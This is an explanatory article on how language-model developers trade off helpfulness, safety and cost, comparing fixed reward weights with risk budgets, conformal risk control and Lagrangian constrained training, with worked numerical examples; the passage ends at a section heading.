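# Balancing Competing Objectives in Language Models: Fixed Weights and Statistically Controlled Risk

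## Competing objectives and how they are measured

Developers usually want a large language model to be helpful, harmless, correct, and inexpensive to run. These goals agree on most requests, but when they conflict, the developer needs a rule for how much of one goal to give up for another. The older kind of rule gives each goal a fixed weight and adds up the weighted scores. A newer family of methods sets a limit on one kind of failure, then uses scored examples to find a setting that keeps the average failure within that limit.

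Suppose a user asks what battery, current and wire length are needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. Fireworks crews need these figures, but somebody building a bomb might too. The most helpful reply would give the figures, while the safest would withhold them. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, put this request to o3, an OpenAI model whose safety training had taught it either to comply or to refuse, and it answered in full. When they reworded the request to sound more sinister, o3 refused, though the request was for the same information. GPT-5, whose training graded the safety of its replies, withheld the figures and referred the user to fireworks safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets.

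The difficulty persists in newer models. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test that holds the task fixed and varies the user's apparent intent, found models that looked safe on average but changed their behaviour after a minor paraphrase. Some of the failures involved no trade-off, since a model can give an answer that is both vague and unsafe.

The conflict between cost and accuracy is simpler. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) compares two OpenAI models on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that target popular misconceptions. The small model, GPT-4.1 nano, answered 55.9% correctly at about 3 cents per thousand questions, while the full GPT-4.1 answered 83.3% correctly at 62 cents. If nano's confidence scores for the four answers to a question were 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, its top answer would, taken at face value, have only a 30% chance of being correct. The larger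 model would be more likely to answer correctly, but it costs about twenty times as much.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually ask people which of two replies to the same request is better, rather than writing down what makes a reply good. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. People prefer a reply that drafts a polite apology with a new deadline to one that tells the student to say they're busy and let the professor deal with it.

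Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many such choices into a reward, which is one number per reply. In the standard recipe, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, engineers take a language model and change its last layer so that it outputs a score instead of text. This is the reward model. The Bradley-Terry model, a much older piece of statistics, links scores to choices. If two replies have rewards r₁ and r₂, a person picks the first with probability

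P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The reward model assigns each reply a numerical reward, and the difference between two rewards determines the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first reply to the second. This probability is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if the first is higher by 1 and 88% if it is higher by 2. Engineers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit people's recorded choices as well as possible. The language model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

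Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on human choices without a separate reward model. For the language model that does best under a given reward and drift penalty β, the reward of a reply equals β times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a term that depends only on the request. The ratio is the reply's probability under this model divided by its probability under the original model. Two replies to the same request share the extra term, so it cancels when their rewards are compared, and engineers can fit the language model to the human choices directly.

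Both methods use only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no probability. As Zeng and colleagues point out, the comparisons therefore do not determine a unique reward unless someone fixes the value of a reference reply. A reward of 2.4 has no meaning by itself, so it cannot show whether a reply is safe enough to send.

A single number also can't show that one reply is better in one respect and worse in another. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One reply refuses and mentions the legal risks. The other gives a complete, well-organized answer, so it is more helpful but less safe. An annotator who can record only one choice has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety without recording that weighting, and the reward model then learns some blend of many annotators' weightings.

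The remedy is to ask annotators about helpfulness and harm separately. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected one set of conversations in which workers sought help and picked the more helpful reply, and another in which they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. Dai and colleagues had annotators judge the same pairs of replies on both counts, which shows where the two objectives conflict in individual cases. They then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Annotators had also labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and the training used these labels to set zero on the cost scale at the boundary between the two, a reference point that the reward scale lacks.

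### Loss, risk and the risk budget

When systems are scored on two objectives, there is usually no single best one. The Pareto front is the set of options for which no alternative improves one objective without worsening another. In a comparison of GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1, both are on the front because nano is cheaper and GPT-4.1 is more accurate. A third model that cost 70 cents and got 80% right would not be on the front, because GPT-4.1 is both cheaper and more accurate than it. Overman and Bayati observe that RLHF and DPO each produce one point on the front, so a developer who wants a different point has to train again.

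The developer needs a few more terms to choose a point by how often things go wrong. A company that puts a safety filter behind its chatbot will serve as an example.

- Loss is the harm or error scored on one case. Here it is 1 if the chatbot sends a reply that breaks the safety policy and 0 if it does not.
- Risk is the average loss over the cases the system will meet, so 50 violations in every 1,000 future requests make a risk of 0.05.
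- The risk budget, α, is the highest risk the company will accept, say 0.05.
- The threshold, λ, is the single adjustable number that decides how readily the system acts. In this example the filter withholds any reply whose unsafety score is above λ.
- The calibration set consists of held-out, scored examples that the company uses to choose λ after training is over: say 200 past requests, with replies that people have checked for violations.

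The table works this through with invented numbers.

| Threshold λ | Replies withheld, of 200 | Violations sent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 24 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 14 | 15 | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 31 | 8 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 70 | 3 | 1.5% |

With a budget of 5%, the company would choose a threshold of 0.6. A threshold of 0.4 also stays within the budget, but it withholds more than twice as many replies, many of them harmless. The 4% is only an average over 200 cases, and a different 200 might have given 6%. Conformal risk control (CRC), the main calibration rule in this field, therefore adds a safety margin that shrinks as the calibration set grows.

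Extending the result from calibration cases to future ones requires exchangeability, which means that reordering all these cases would not change their joint probability. Roughly, the next request could just as well have been one of the 200 calibration requests. Requests drawn at random from the same month's traffic satisfy this assumption. If the company calibrates on homework questions and then opens the chatbot to hackers, the assumption fails and the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

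A loss can measure something other than harm. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts a loss to the provider whenever the system declines to answer or draws a second reply, and sets budgets for those losses. The arithmetic is the same whatever the loss measures, so the choice of loss is the most consequential decision in the procedure.

### The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset

Overman and Bayati test their method on the same public dataset as Joshi and colleagues, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, which Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) built at Peking University. It has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels, and 166,800 comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. The data differs from ordinary chatbot traffic because language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, on instructions to produce harmful questions in 19 categories from insults to national security, and small open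 models of the Llama family wrote the replies.

For each pair of replies, annotators judged separately which was more helpful and which was safer. Each unsafe reply also has a severity level. Minor harm is legal and causes slight discomfort or limited social impact. Moderate harm calls for professional or government intervention and can include an individual's death. Severe harm affects groups and requires national or international resources to repair. Overman and Bayati code these levels as 1, 2 and 3, with 0 for a safe reply.

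The helpfulness and harmlessness labels agree on one sample pair of replies and conflict on another. In the first, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One reply explains how, the other warns against it and suggests a lawyer, and the annotators judged the warning both more helpful and less harmful. In the second, a user wants to break into a government database. Both replies describe phishing attacks, and the annotators found one more helpful and the other less harmful, while rating the harm in both as severe.

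Overman and Bayati kept only hard cases, meaning pairs in which the more helpful reply was the less safe one and the two severity levels differed. (The database pair would not qualify, since both its replies are at level 3.) They count about 90,000 prompts in the dataset, twice the figure in the dataset paper. On that count, the 3,552 examples they kept are about 4% of the total, so sharp conflicts are uncommon even among deliberately dangerous questions.

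The labels have weaknesses that carry over into any risk computed from them. Agreement between different groups of judges (crowdworkers, quality controllers, researchers and GPT-4) ranged from 82% to 88%, and it may have been inflated because GPT-4 had suggested labels to the annotators. The numerical coding is a bigger problem, because averaging treats one severe case as equal to three minor ones. By the dataset's own definitions, a terrorist attack counts the same as three instances of foul language. A budget of 0.3 for average severity would therefore permit either 30% of replies to be mildly harmful or 10% to be severely harmful.

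### A weight or a budget

A developer with two scores in hand can give two quite different instructions. One is "value safety at 0.3 of helpfulness". The 0.3 is a trade-off weight, the number that multiplies one objective's score before it is added to another's:

total = helpfulness + 0.3 × safety.

Suppose a detailed reply scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and a cautious reply scores 0.6 and 1.0. If the total is helpfulness plus 0.3 times safety, the detailed reply ranks higher, with 0.96 against 0.90. At any weight above 0.375, the cautious reply would rank higher. The weight sets how much helpfulness can make up for a loss of safety, but the developer learns how many violations it leads to only by running the system and counting them. When Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-5, they multiplied the two scores instead of adding them, which gives 0.18 for the detailed reply and 0.60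 for the cautious one. A reply with a safety score of zero then gets a total of zero, however helpful it is, but multiplying the scores does not fix the violation rate either.

The other instruction is to be as helpful as possible while keeping violations below 5%. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that non-negotiable requirements should take this form. A limit has the same units as the thing it limits. A system either meets it or doesn't, so an outsider can check it, and nobody can relax it without visibly changing the number. A developer who lowers a weight, by contrast, can describe the change as tuning. Ramirez and colleagues still prefer weights for soft preferences with no natural cut-off, and they concede that a model can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data. Held-out calibration data address that last problem.

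The 5% limit requires more work at the start, because the developer must define a violation and find people or a trusted model to label examples. The developer can then enforce the limit at four places in the system.

Training changes the model itself. Dai and colleagues maximise expected helpfulness under a cap on expected cost, with a weight on cost that rises while the model is over the cap and falls once it is under. A filter leaves the model unchanged and withholds replies whose unsafety score is too high. A router decides which of two models answers. In Conformal Arbitrage, Overman and Bayati's method, a Primary model serves the main objective and passes close decisions to a Guardian, which may be a safer model, a more accurate one or a person. The developer can also change the output policy, the rule that determines what the user receives. For instance, the system might generate another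 reply or open with a warning that it is uncertain, as Joshi and colleagues suggest.

Training requires access to the model's internal parameters, and changing the cap generally requires a new training run. Filters and routers don't need this access, so a company that rents its models over the internet can use them too. If the company later decides that a 5% cap is too high, it can compute a new threshold from the examples it already has.

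## Why fixed trade-off weights are fragile

In its usual form, the weighted sum of two scores is

total = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × safety,

with w between 0 and 1. At w = 1 only helpfulness counts, and at w = 0 only safety does. The developer picks a value in between, then trains the model, or chooses among its replies, to get the highest total. Researchers call this linear scalarization, because it reduces several objectives to one number (a scalar) by plain addition. It is the default method, and some of its problems remain however carefully the developer picks w.

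### Trade-offs that no weight selects

Suppose a system can respond to a risky request in three ways. A full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. A refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. A partial answer, with general information but no dangerous detail, scores 0.45 on both. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, the totals are w for the full answer, 1 − w for the refusal and 0.45 for the partial answer. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the partial answer never has the highest total. It is still on the Pareto front, because switching to either of the other responses improves one score and worsens the other.

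A plot of the three options, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, shows why no w selects the partial answer. For a given w, all points with the same total lie on a straight line, and w sets its slope. The option with the highest total is the last one the line touches as it moves outward at that slope. This option is always on the outer edge of the outline that a rubber band would form around all the options. Here that edge runs straight from (1, 0) to (0, 1) through (0.5, 0.5), and the partial answer lies below this edge. If the partial answer scored 0.55 on both counts, it would push the edge outward, and any w between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it.

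Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the general version in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, using the supporting hyperplane theorem. With more than two objectives, the line becomes a flat surface called a hyperplane, and the weights set its tilt. The hyperplane can touch the parts of the front that bulge outward, but never the inside of a hollow.

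However, the system could toss a fair coin between the full answer and the refusal, for an average of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the partial answer on both scores. This is less contrived than it sounds, because language models already pick their words partly at random. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) formalise the idea in *SURF* for an optimiser that can choose any probabilities over replies, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model included in each objective. If one describes such a system by how often it takes each action, rather than by its internal parameters, the problem has no hollows, and every point on the front can be reached with some weight.

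But no user receives the average. Half the people who send the risky request get the complete dangerous answer, and the other half get nothing. A user can also ask repeatedly, and five independent tries give a 97% chance of at least one full answer. The partial answer would have given every user the same modest help without the dangerous detail.

How much this matters depends on the objective. A company that sends half its questions to a cheap model and half to an expensive one cares about the total bill, so averaging is fine. Averaging is much less acceptable when the objective is to avoid giving bomb-making instructions. A cap on average risk doesn't rule out choosing at random either. A system that gives a harmful reply to a random 5% of requests has an average loss of 5%, so it meets a 5% cap.

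Randomising also leaves a practical nuisance, which is the main subject of Jiang and colleagues' paper: equal steps in the weight produce unequal steps along the front. Take only the full answer and the refusal, let the original model choose each half the time, and set the drift penalty β to 0.1. The best policy then gives the full answer with probability

1 / (1 + e^−((2w − 1)/β)).

That is 50% at w = 0.5, 88% at w = 0.6 and 98% at w = 0.7, so a weight of 0.6 doesn't mean 60% helpfulness. A developer who tried all eleven weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 would get eight models that each almost always behaved one way and only three with a real mixture. Jiang and colleagues address this uneven spacing by training at a few weights, measuring how far apart the resulting models lie on the front, and using those distances to choose better weights. In their tests, which included language models,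 this covered the front more evenly than the alternatives. The developer still has to inspect the models and pick one.

### The weight depends on the units of the scores

In the earlier example, a detailed reply scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and a cautious one scores 0.6 and 1.0. At w = 0.75, the detailed reply wins by 0.725 to 0.700. If the safety scorer used a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, every safety score would double and the cautious reply would win by 0.950 to 0.775, even though neither reply had changed. Doubling the safety scores has the same effect on the ranking as lowering w from 0.75 to 0.6.

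Somebody would probably notice a change from a 0–1 scale to a 0–2 scale. A change in the scale of a learned reward model is harder to notice because nobody chose that scale. Suppose clearer instructions make annotators more consistent about safety, so that agreement on a typical pair of replies rises from 73% to 88%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, retraining the safety model then doubles the gap between the two replies' safety scores. Safety now counts for twice as much, even though w is still 0.75.

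*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) lists three defects of weighted reward sums: sensitivity to scale, mismatched calibration and interference between gradients. The obvious fix for sensitivity to scale is to normalise each score by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. This removes the arbitrary units, but it makes the trade-off depend on the data used to measure the spread. If nearly all the replies in a batch are safe, the safety scores have a tiny spread, and dividing by it turns trivial differences into large ones.

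### A weight does not state a failure rate

Suppose a developer has settled on a weight, and the resulting model breaks the safety policy on 2% of ordinary requests and 20% of borderline ones. If 5% of requests are borderline, the overall violation rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%.

If the share of borderline requests rises to 20%, the rate becomes

0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 20% = 5.6%.

The rate has almost doubled, although the model and the weight are the same. A company with a 5% limit would exceed it once about one in six requests was borderline, and the formula for the total would not show this.

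A threshold calibrated when 5% of requests were borderline is vulnerable to the same change, because the new requests are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. But the threshold has a stated limit and a stated assumption, so the company knows what to measure again and can compute a new threshold from fresh examples. With a weight, it would have to find a new value by trial and error. Dai and colleagues tried to avoid that search by letting the coefficient adjust during training, and they compared this method with several fixed coefficients.

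### Conflicting gradients

The problems so far would exist even if training worked perfectly. In practice, training on a weighted sum can also miss available improvements. A model learns through many small updates to its parameters, and each objective's gradient gives the direction of change that improves that objective fastest. When the objectives are combined in a weighted sum, each update is based on the weighted sum of their gradients.

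In a hypothetical model with two parameters, raising the first by one unit improves helpfulness by 4 and worsens safety by 1. Raising the second by one unit improves both by 1. With equal weights, the combined update raises the first parameter by 1.5 and the second by 1, so helpfulness gains 7 and safety loses 0.5, even though raising only the second parameter would have improved both.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, correct the update before applying it. They search a region around the weighted gradient, whose size is set by a constant c, for the direction that maximizes the smallest gain among the objectives. In the two-parameter example, with c = 0.4, the corrected update raises the parameters by about 0.99 and 1.51, so helpfulness gains 5.5 and safety gains 0.5.

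This correction comes from an existing method, conflict-averse gradient descent. When Chen and colleagues applied it to language models, they found that it could overcorrect. For example, it could heavily favour conciseness even if a developer gave that objective a weight of only 0.2. They therefore cap each objective's share of the correction at the developer's weight for it.

They tested this on 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. In 60% of the pairs the better summary was also the longer one, so the two labels conflicted. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model under five weightings with each of three methods: their own, a plain weighted sum of DPO losses, and AMoPO, an earlier method that adapts the weights. When the weights were unequal, the two alternatives generally improved the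 favoured objective and worsened the other. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved the quality of the Llama model's summaries, but only their method also made the summaries more concise.

The safety results are less clear-cut. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on helpfulness and harmlessness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF and had GPT-5.1 compare the replies, with instructions to put harmlessness first. Their method's win rate was 79% in one comparison and 43% in another, and it fell below 50% in several where helpfulness had a weight of 0.2 or 0.5. They explain that at high harmlessness weights their models were slightly less harmless than the rivals but much more helpful, which would not raise the win rate under those instructions. They also needed different values of c for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, so the method adds a second number to tune.

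The convergence theorem for this correction shows that, under standard smoothness assumptions, training settles at a point where no small step improves the original weighted loss. The correction changes the path training takes and may lead to a better stopping point, but the weights still determine which points qualify.

### Changing the weights during training

Another approach is to keep the weighted sum but change the weights during training. Lu and colleagues observed that models learn some objectives faster than others. For example, a model quickly learns to write short answers, but a fixed weight keeps rewarding brevity long after there is nothing left to gain.

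One remedy keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is higher when the latest version of the model extends the Pareto front. The other remedy drops the developer's preferences and recomputes the weights at every step. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points the same way as the gradients of the other objectives.

The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B on Math500, a set of competition mathematics problems, for accuracy, short answers and clear step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the results of the gradient-based remedy with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Each figure is an average over the model versions that were on the Pareto front during training.

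| Weights (accuracy, conciseness, clarity) | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed: one third each | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed: 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Recomputed at every step | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

The recomputed weights cut the length by more than a fifth without reducing accuracy. Among the three fixed settings, doubling the weight on accuracy from 0.25 to 0.50 raised accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, and the setting with the most weight on short answers did not produce the shortest ones, so the fixed weights gave the developer hardly any control in this experiment.

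With a second algorithm, REINFORCE, recomputing the weights gave 80.2% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for the best fixed setting. With a third, RLOO, it gave shorter and clearer answers than the best fixed setting, but accuracy was one percentage point lower. The remedy that kept the developer's weights raised accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% in one GRPO setting and lowered it from 83.2% to 82.5% in another.

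Lu and colleagues present changing the weights during training as a way to reach non-convex regions of the Pareto front. The gains may come more from timing, since the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2 and most of the difference went to accuracy, which took longest to learn. With three or more objectives, the update rule also tends to reduce the weight of any objective whose gradient opposes all the others. Safety may well be such an objective, so the rule would need monitoring if safety were included. The gains were limited on two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which consistently became less accurate as their answers became shorter.

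A follow-up with the same first author had less encouraging results. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared nine ways of combining objectives, including fixed weights, the earlier paper's recomputed weights and several methods that work on gradients. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. On the same mathematics problems, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19.

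To check whether training in general was to blame, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on accuracy alone. It ended at 53.5% accuracy, against 35.9% when trained on accuracy, conciseness and clarity with equal weights. Early in training the two versions had been close, at 51% and 47%. The pattern was similar on other tasks. On a programming test, the share of correct programs fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On a news summarisation task, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and covered almost nothing.

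Lu and Jiang trace part of the problem to a condition on the model's current replies. A small update improves an objective if replies with a higher weighted total also tend to score higher on that objective. Suppose a model's short answers are usually wrong, its long ones are usually right, and brevity dominates the total. The replies with the highest totals will then be short and mostly wrong, and training will produce more of them. The condition can hold early in training and fail later, because the model's replies change.

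The condition is only a partial explanation. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from its peak even though the warning sign almost never appeared, and interference arose where the gradients did not strongly conflict by the usual definitions. Interference also depended heavily on the model. Of the 19 runs with interference, 18 involved two Qwen2.5 models, while on the newer Qwen3-1.7B only plain fixed weights caused it. Lu and Jiang's remedy increases an objective's weight when its link with the total becomes too weak. At its strongest setting, it raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%, with some loss of conciseness, but it did not prevent the collapse of the summaries.

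### Replacing the sum with a curve

A nonlinear rule for combining objectives might reach trade-offs that a weighted sum misses where the frontier of possible trade-offs curves inward. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tests four such rules with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The tests used control tasks, such as simulated walking robots and the heating of a large building, not language models. The gradients of different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps.

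All four rules failed. A smooth maximum, meant to focus training on the worst-performing objective, had no setting that was both stable and different from a plain sum. A bonus for approaching the best known results rewarded the model for being in a promising situation, regardless of what it did there. A rule from bargaining theory gave each objective a weight inversely proportional to its margin over a minimum value, which magnified estimation errors. For example, if the true margin is 0.10 and the estimate is 0.05, the weight is twice what it should be. The last rule switched abruptly between a sum and a curve during training, which caused instability.

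Ambadkar and colleagues explain all four the same way. PPO limits how far a single update can change the model's behaviour, and engineers set that limit assuming the learning signal stays a steady size. A curved rule changes the signal's size from one batch to the next, so the limit becomes too loose in some directions and too tight in others. Their own method returns to the weighted sum, applying PPO's limit to each objective separately before adding the results, so that opposing signals cancel less. They concede that it still cannot reach the hollows.

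This is evidence against only four rules inside one algorithm. One of the four may not have been tested fairly, because the published formula applies the smooth maximum to quantities that training is meant to increase. It would therefore favour the objective that is already gaining most, the opposite of its stated purpose. Lu and Jiang's comparison also included a curved rule, smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which concentrates on the objective that is furthest behind. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it ended with 44% accuracy, one of the best results, but its accuracy too had fallen at least 10 percentage points from its peak. Its answers were also three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's own method.

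### How developers combine scores in practice

Two reports from large developers describe rules other than weighted sums. One is Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), which covers a family of open models trained with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta tagged the prompts that might draw unsafe replies. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged or the reply's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

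Among the three options from earlier, this rule picks the flat refusal on a tagged prompt, because only safety counts there. On an untagged prompt, it picks the partial answer, which earns 0.45. The full answer earns 0 because its safety score is 0, and the refusal earns 0 because its helpfulness score is 0. The rule can therefore select an option that no weighted sum would. Its drawback is that the reward can jump when the safety score crosses 0.15. On an untagged prompt, two replies with the same helpfulness score of 0.90 but safety scores of 0.14 and 0.16 would receive rewards of 0.14 and 0.90.

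Meta chose the cut-off of 0.15 using labelled data. On its safety test set, 89% of the replies that scored below the cut-off were unsafe, but these made up only 55% of all the unsafe replies. So on untagged prompts, the rule could reward many unsafe replies for being helpful. Unlike a threshold calibrated to control risk, the cut-off shaped the reward during training and set no limit on how often the finished model would fail. Meta also rescaled the combined reward to keep training stable and to balance it against the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the units mattered here too.

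OpenAI's rule for GPT-5, which multiplies the two scores, avoids the cliff. Yuan and colleagues grade safety from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor or borderline cases. They give helpfulness credit for doing what the user asked and for a clear refusal that offers useful alternatives, so a reply that withholds the dangerous part can still score well.

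Multiplying the scores avoids two of the weighted sum's defects. The full answer and the refusal both get a product of 0, while the partial answer gets about 0.20 and ranks highest. Choosing randomly between the full answer and the refusal doesn't help, because both earn 0. Doubling every safety score also doubles every product, so the ranking of the replies doesn't change. The product is a curved rule, like the ones that failed under PPO, but OpenAI applies it to each reply before passing the reward to the learning algorithm, which then receives one ordinary number per reply. That may be why it didn't cause similar problems.

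Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, the first trained to comply or refuse and the second trained with the product. Human reviewers compared their replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the second version's replies as safe, against 87% for the first, and found the second more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. Automatic grading on about 9,000 prompts gave broadly similar results, although the second version was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests.

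This experiment compares the product with refusal training, so it can't show whether a well-chosen weighted sum would have done as well. Even with the product, reviewers judged about one reply in ten unsafe or borderline unsafe, on prompts OpenAI picked for being risky.

### The case for weights

Weights remain the default because a weighted sum takes one line of code, works with any training algorithm, and needs no definition of a violation or calibration set. The alternatives usually require more computation. Methods that compare gradients have to compute one for each objective, and Lu and colleagues used only the model's middle layers to keep the computation manageable.

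Fixed weights are also adequate when the objectives improve together. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy and clarity both rose under fixed weights. Final accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 83.0% for Lu and Jiang's more elaborate controller.

How easily a developer can change a weight depends on where the system uses it. If the weights were used in training, a new balance often requires costly retraining, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*. Their method leaves the model unchanged and uses reward models to adjust the probability of each next word as the model writes. The user's weights limit how strongly each objective can affect that probability, and changing them requires no training. A simpler system could generate ten replies, score each for helpfulness and safety, and send the one with the highest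 weighted total. Changing w would then only require re-ranking the ten replies.

A developer can use such a system to meet a 5% limit on violations. They try several values of w on held-out examples, count the violations at each, and keep the most helpful setting whose violation rate is far enough below 5% to allow for chance. The limit then determines the trade-off, and w serves the same purpose as the threshold λ.

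## Training a model under a constraint

A developer can search for the weight that meets a limit by trying several weights and counting the violations at each. Constrained training does this search in a single run. The developer states the limit, and the algorithm adjusts the weight while the model learns.

### The multiplier

The developer wants a model that will

maximise expected reward − β × drift, subject to expected cost ≤ α.

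Reward measures helpfulness, cost measures harm, drift is the trained model's distance from the original model, and α is the risk budget. The averages are over users' requests and the model's own replies. Dai and colleagues first formulated a stricter condition, that no reply to any request could have a positive cost. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce that condition, so they limited the average cost instead.

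Ordinary training maximises one number and has no place for a side condition. The Lagrangian turns the condition into a charge for excess cost:

L = expected reward − β × drift − μ × (expected cost − α).

The Lagrange multiplier μ, which papers usually write as λ, cannot be negative. If a model's expected cost is above α, raising μ lowers L without limit. If the cost is below α, L is lowest at μ = 0, where it equals the original objective. The model with the highest L when μ is chosen to make L as low as possible is therefore the best model within the limit.

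Training plays both sides. It moves the model's parameters to raise L and moves μ to lower it. Each unit added to μ lowers L by the excess cost, so the update for the multiplier is

μ ← max(0, μ + η × (expected cost − α)),

where η is a step size. Between updates μ × α is a constant, so the model is simply learning to maximise reward − μ × cost, with the usual drift penalty. The multiplier is therefore a trade-off weight that rises while the model is over the limit and falls once it is under.

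Suppose every request is risky and the model either answers in full (reward 1, cost 1) or refuses (reward 0, cost 0). The original model does each half the time, β is 0.1 and the limit is 5%. For any given μ, the best model answers in full with probability 1 / (1 + e^−((1 − μ)/0.1)). With a step size of 0.5, and with the model fully retrained after each update, training would go like this:

| Updates to μ | Multiplier μ | Full answers |
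|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.47 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 63% |
| 3 | 1.24 | 8.6% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 7.3% |
| Many | 1.29 | 5.0% |

In practice, the model takes only a small step between updates and lags behind the multiplier. Even in some very simple problems, the two circle the solution, and only their average over the whole run converges. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that this is of little use to a company that deploys the last version of the model. The paper instead uses "optimistic" updates, which extrapolate from recent changes. The last version then provably converges, provided training can set the probability of every reply freely. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

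### Whether a budget is a weight in disguise

Fixing the weight at 1.29 from the start would have produced the model in the last row of the table, so one might object that the budget is only a roundabout way of choosing a weight.

For this kind of problem the objection is mathematically sound. When training can choose any probabilities over replies, the front has no hollows, so each achievable limit has a matching weight. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show how to compute that weight before training. For a given μ, the highest value of L that any model can reach is

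D(μ) = β × E[ ln E₀ exp((reward − μ × (cost − α)) / β) ],

where E averages over requests and E₀ over the original model's replies. D is convex, and its lowest point over non-negative μ is the right weight. Finding it takes a sample of scored replies and no training at all.

Huang and colleagues scored 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, calculated a weight for each of eight safety targets, and trained a model with each weight. The measured safety gains followed the predictions well, and the models nearly met their targets. A developer can therefore choose a safety target, convert it into a weight, and train once.

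But the conversion holds only for one mix of requests. Suppose half the requests in the earlier example were harmless. The model could then answer 10% of the risky ones and still average a 5% violation rate, and the matching weight would be 1.22 instead of 1.29. If the harmless requests later disappeared, retraining at 1.22 would give a violation rate of 10%, while retraining under the 5% limit would give 5%. Changing β or the scale of the cost scores also changes the matching weight, but none of these changes affects what a 5% violation rate means.

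The match can also fail altogether when training adjusts a model's internal parameters, because the problem may then be non-convex. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The solution is x ≈ 0.524, but no fixed weight c gives it when one minimises cos x + c × sin x instead. Any c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any c above 1 gives x = 0, which leaves the whole allowance unused. A multiplier that is updated during optimisation does reach the solution, but only with an extra damping term, because the plain update fails to converge here too.

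Another experiment tested both approaches on a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. The same 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, served as fixed weights and as step sizes for the multiplier. Fifteen of the step sizes met the target exactly. None of the weights did, although a finer search might have found one. The classifiers trained with a multiplier reached 84% accuracy at the 70% limit, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to it. A poor step size can slow the search or leave it unfinished, but a poor weight changes the problem being solved. Using the multiplier added about 5% to the computation per run.

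Setting a limit and setting a weight can produce the same model. The limit is easier to check only if it has real units, such as violations per hundred replies. A limit of −3 on a learned score is about as hard to interpret as a weight of 1.29.

### Safe RLHF

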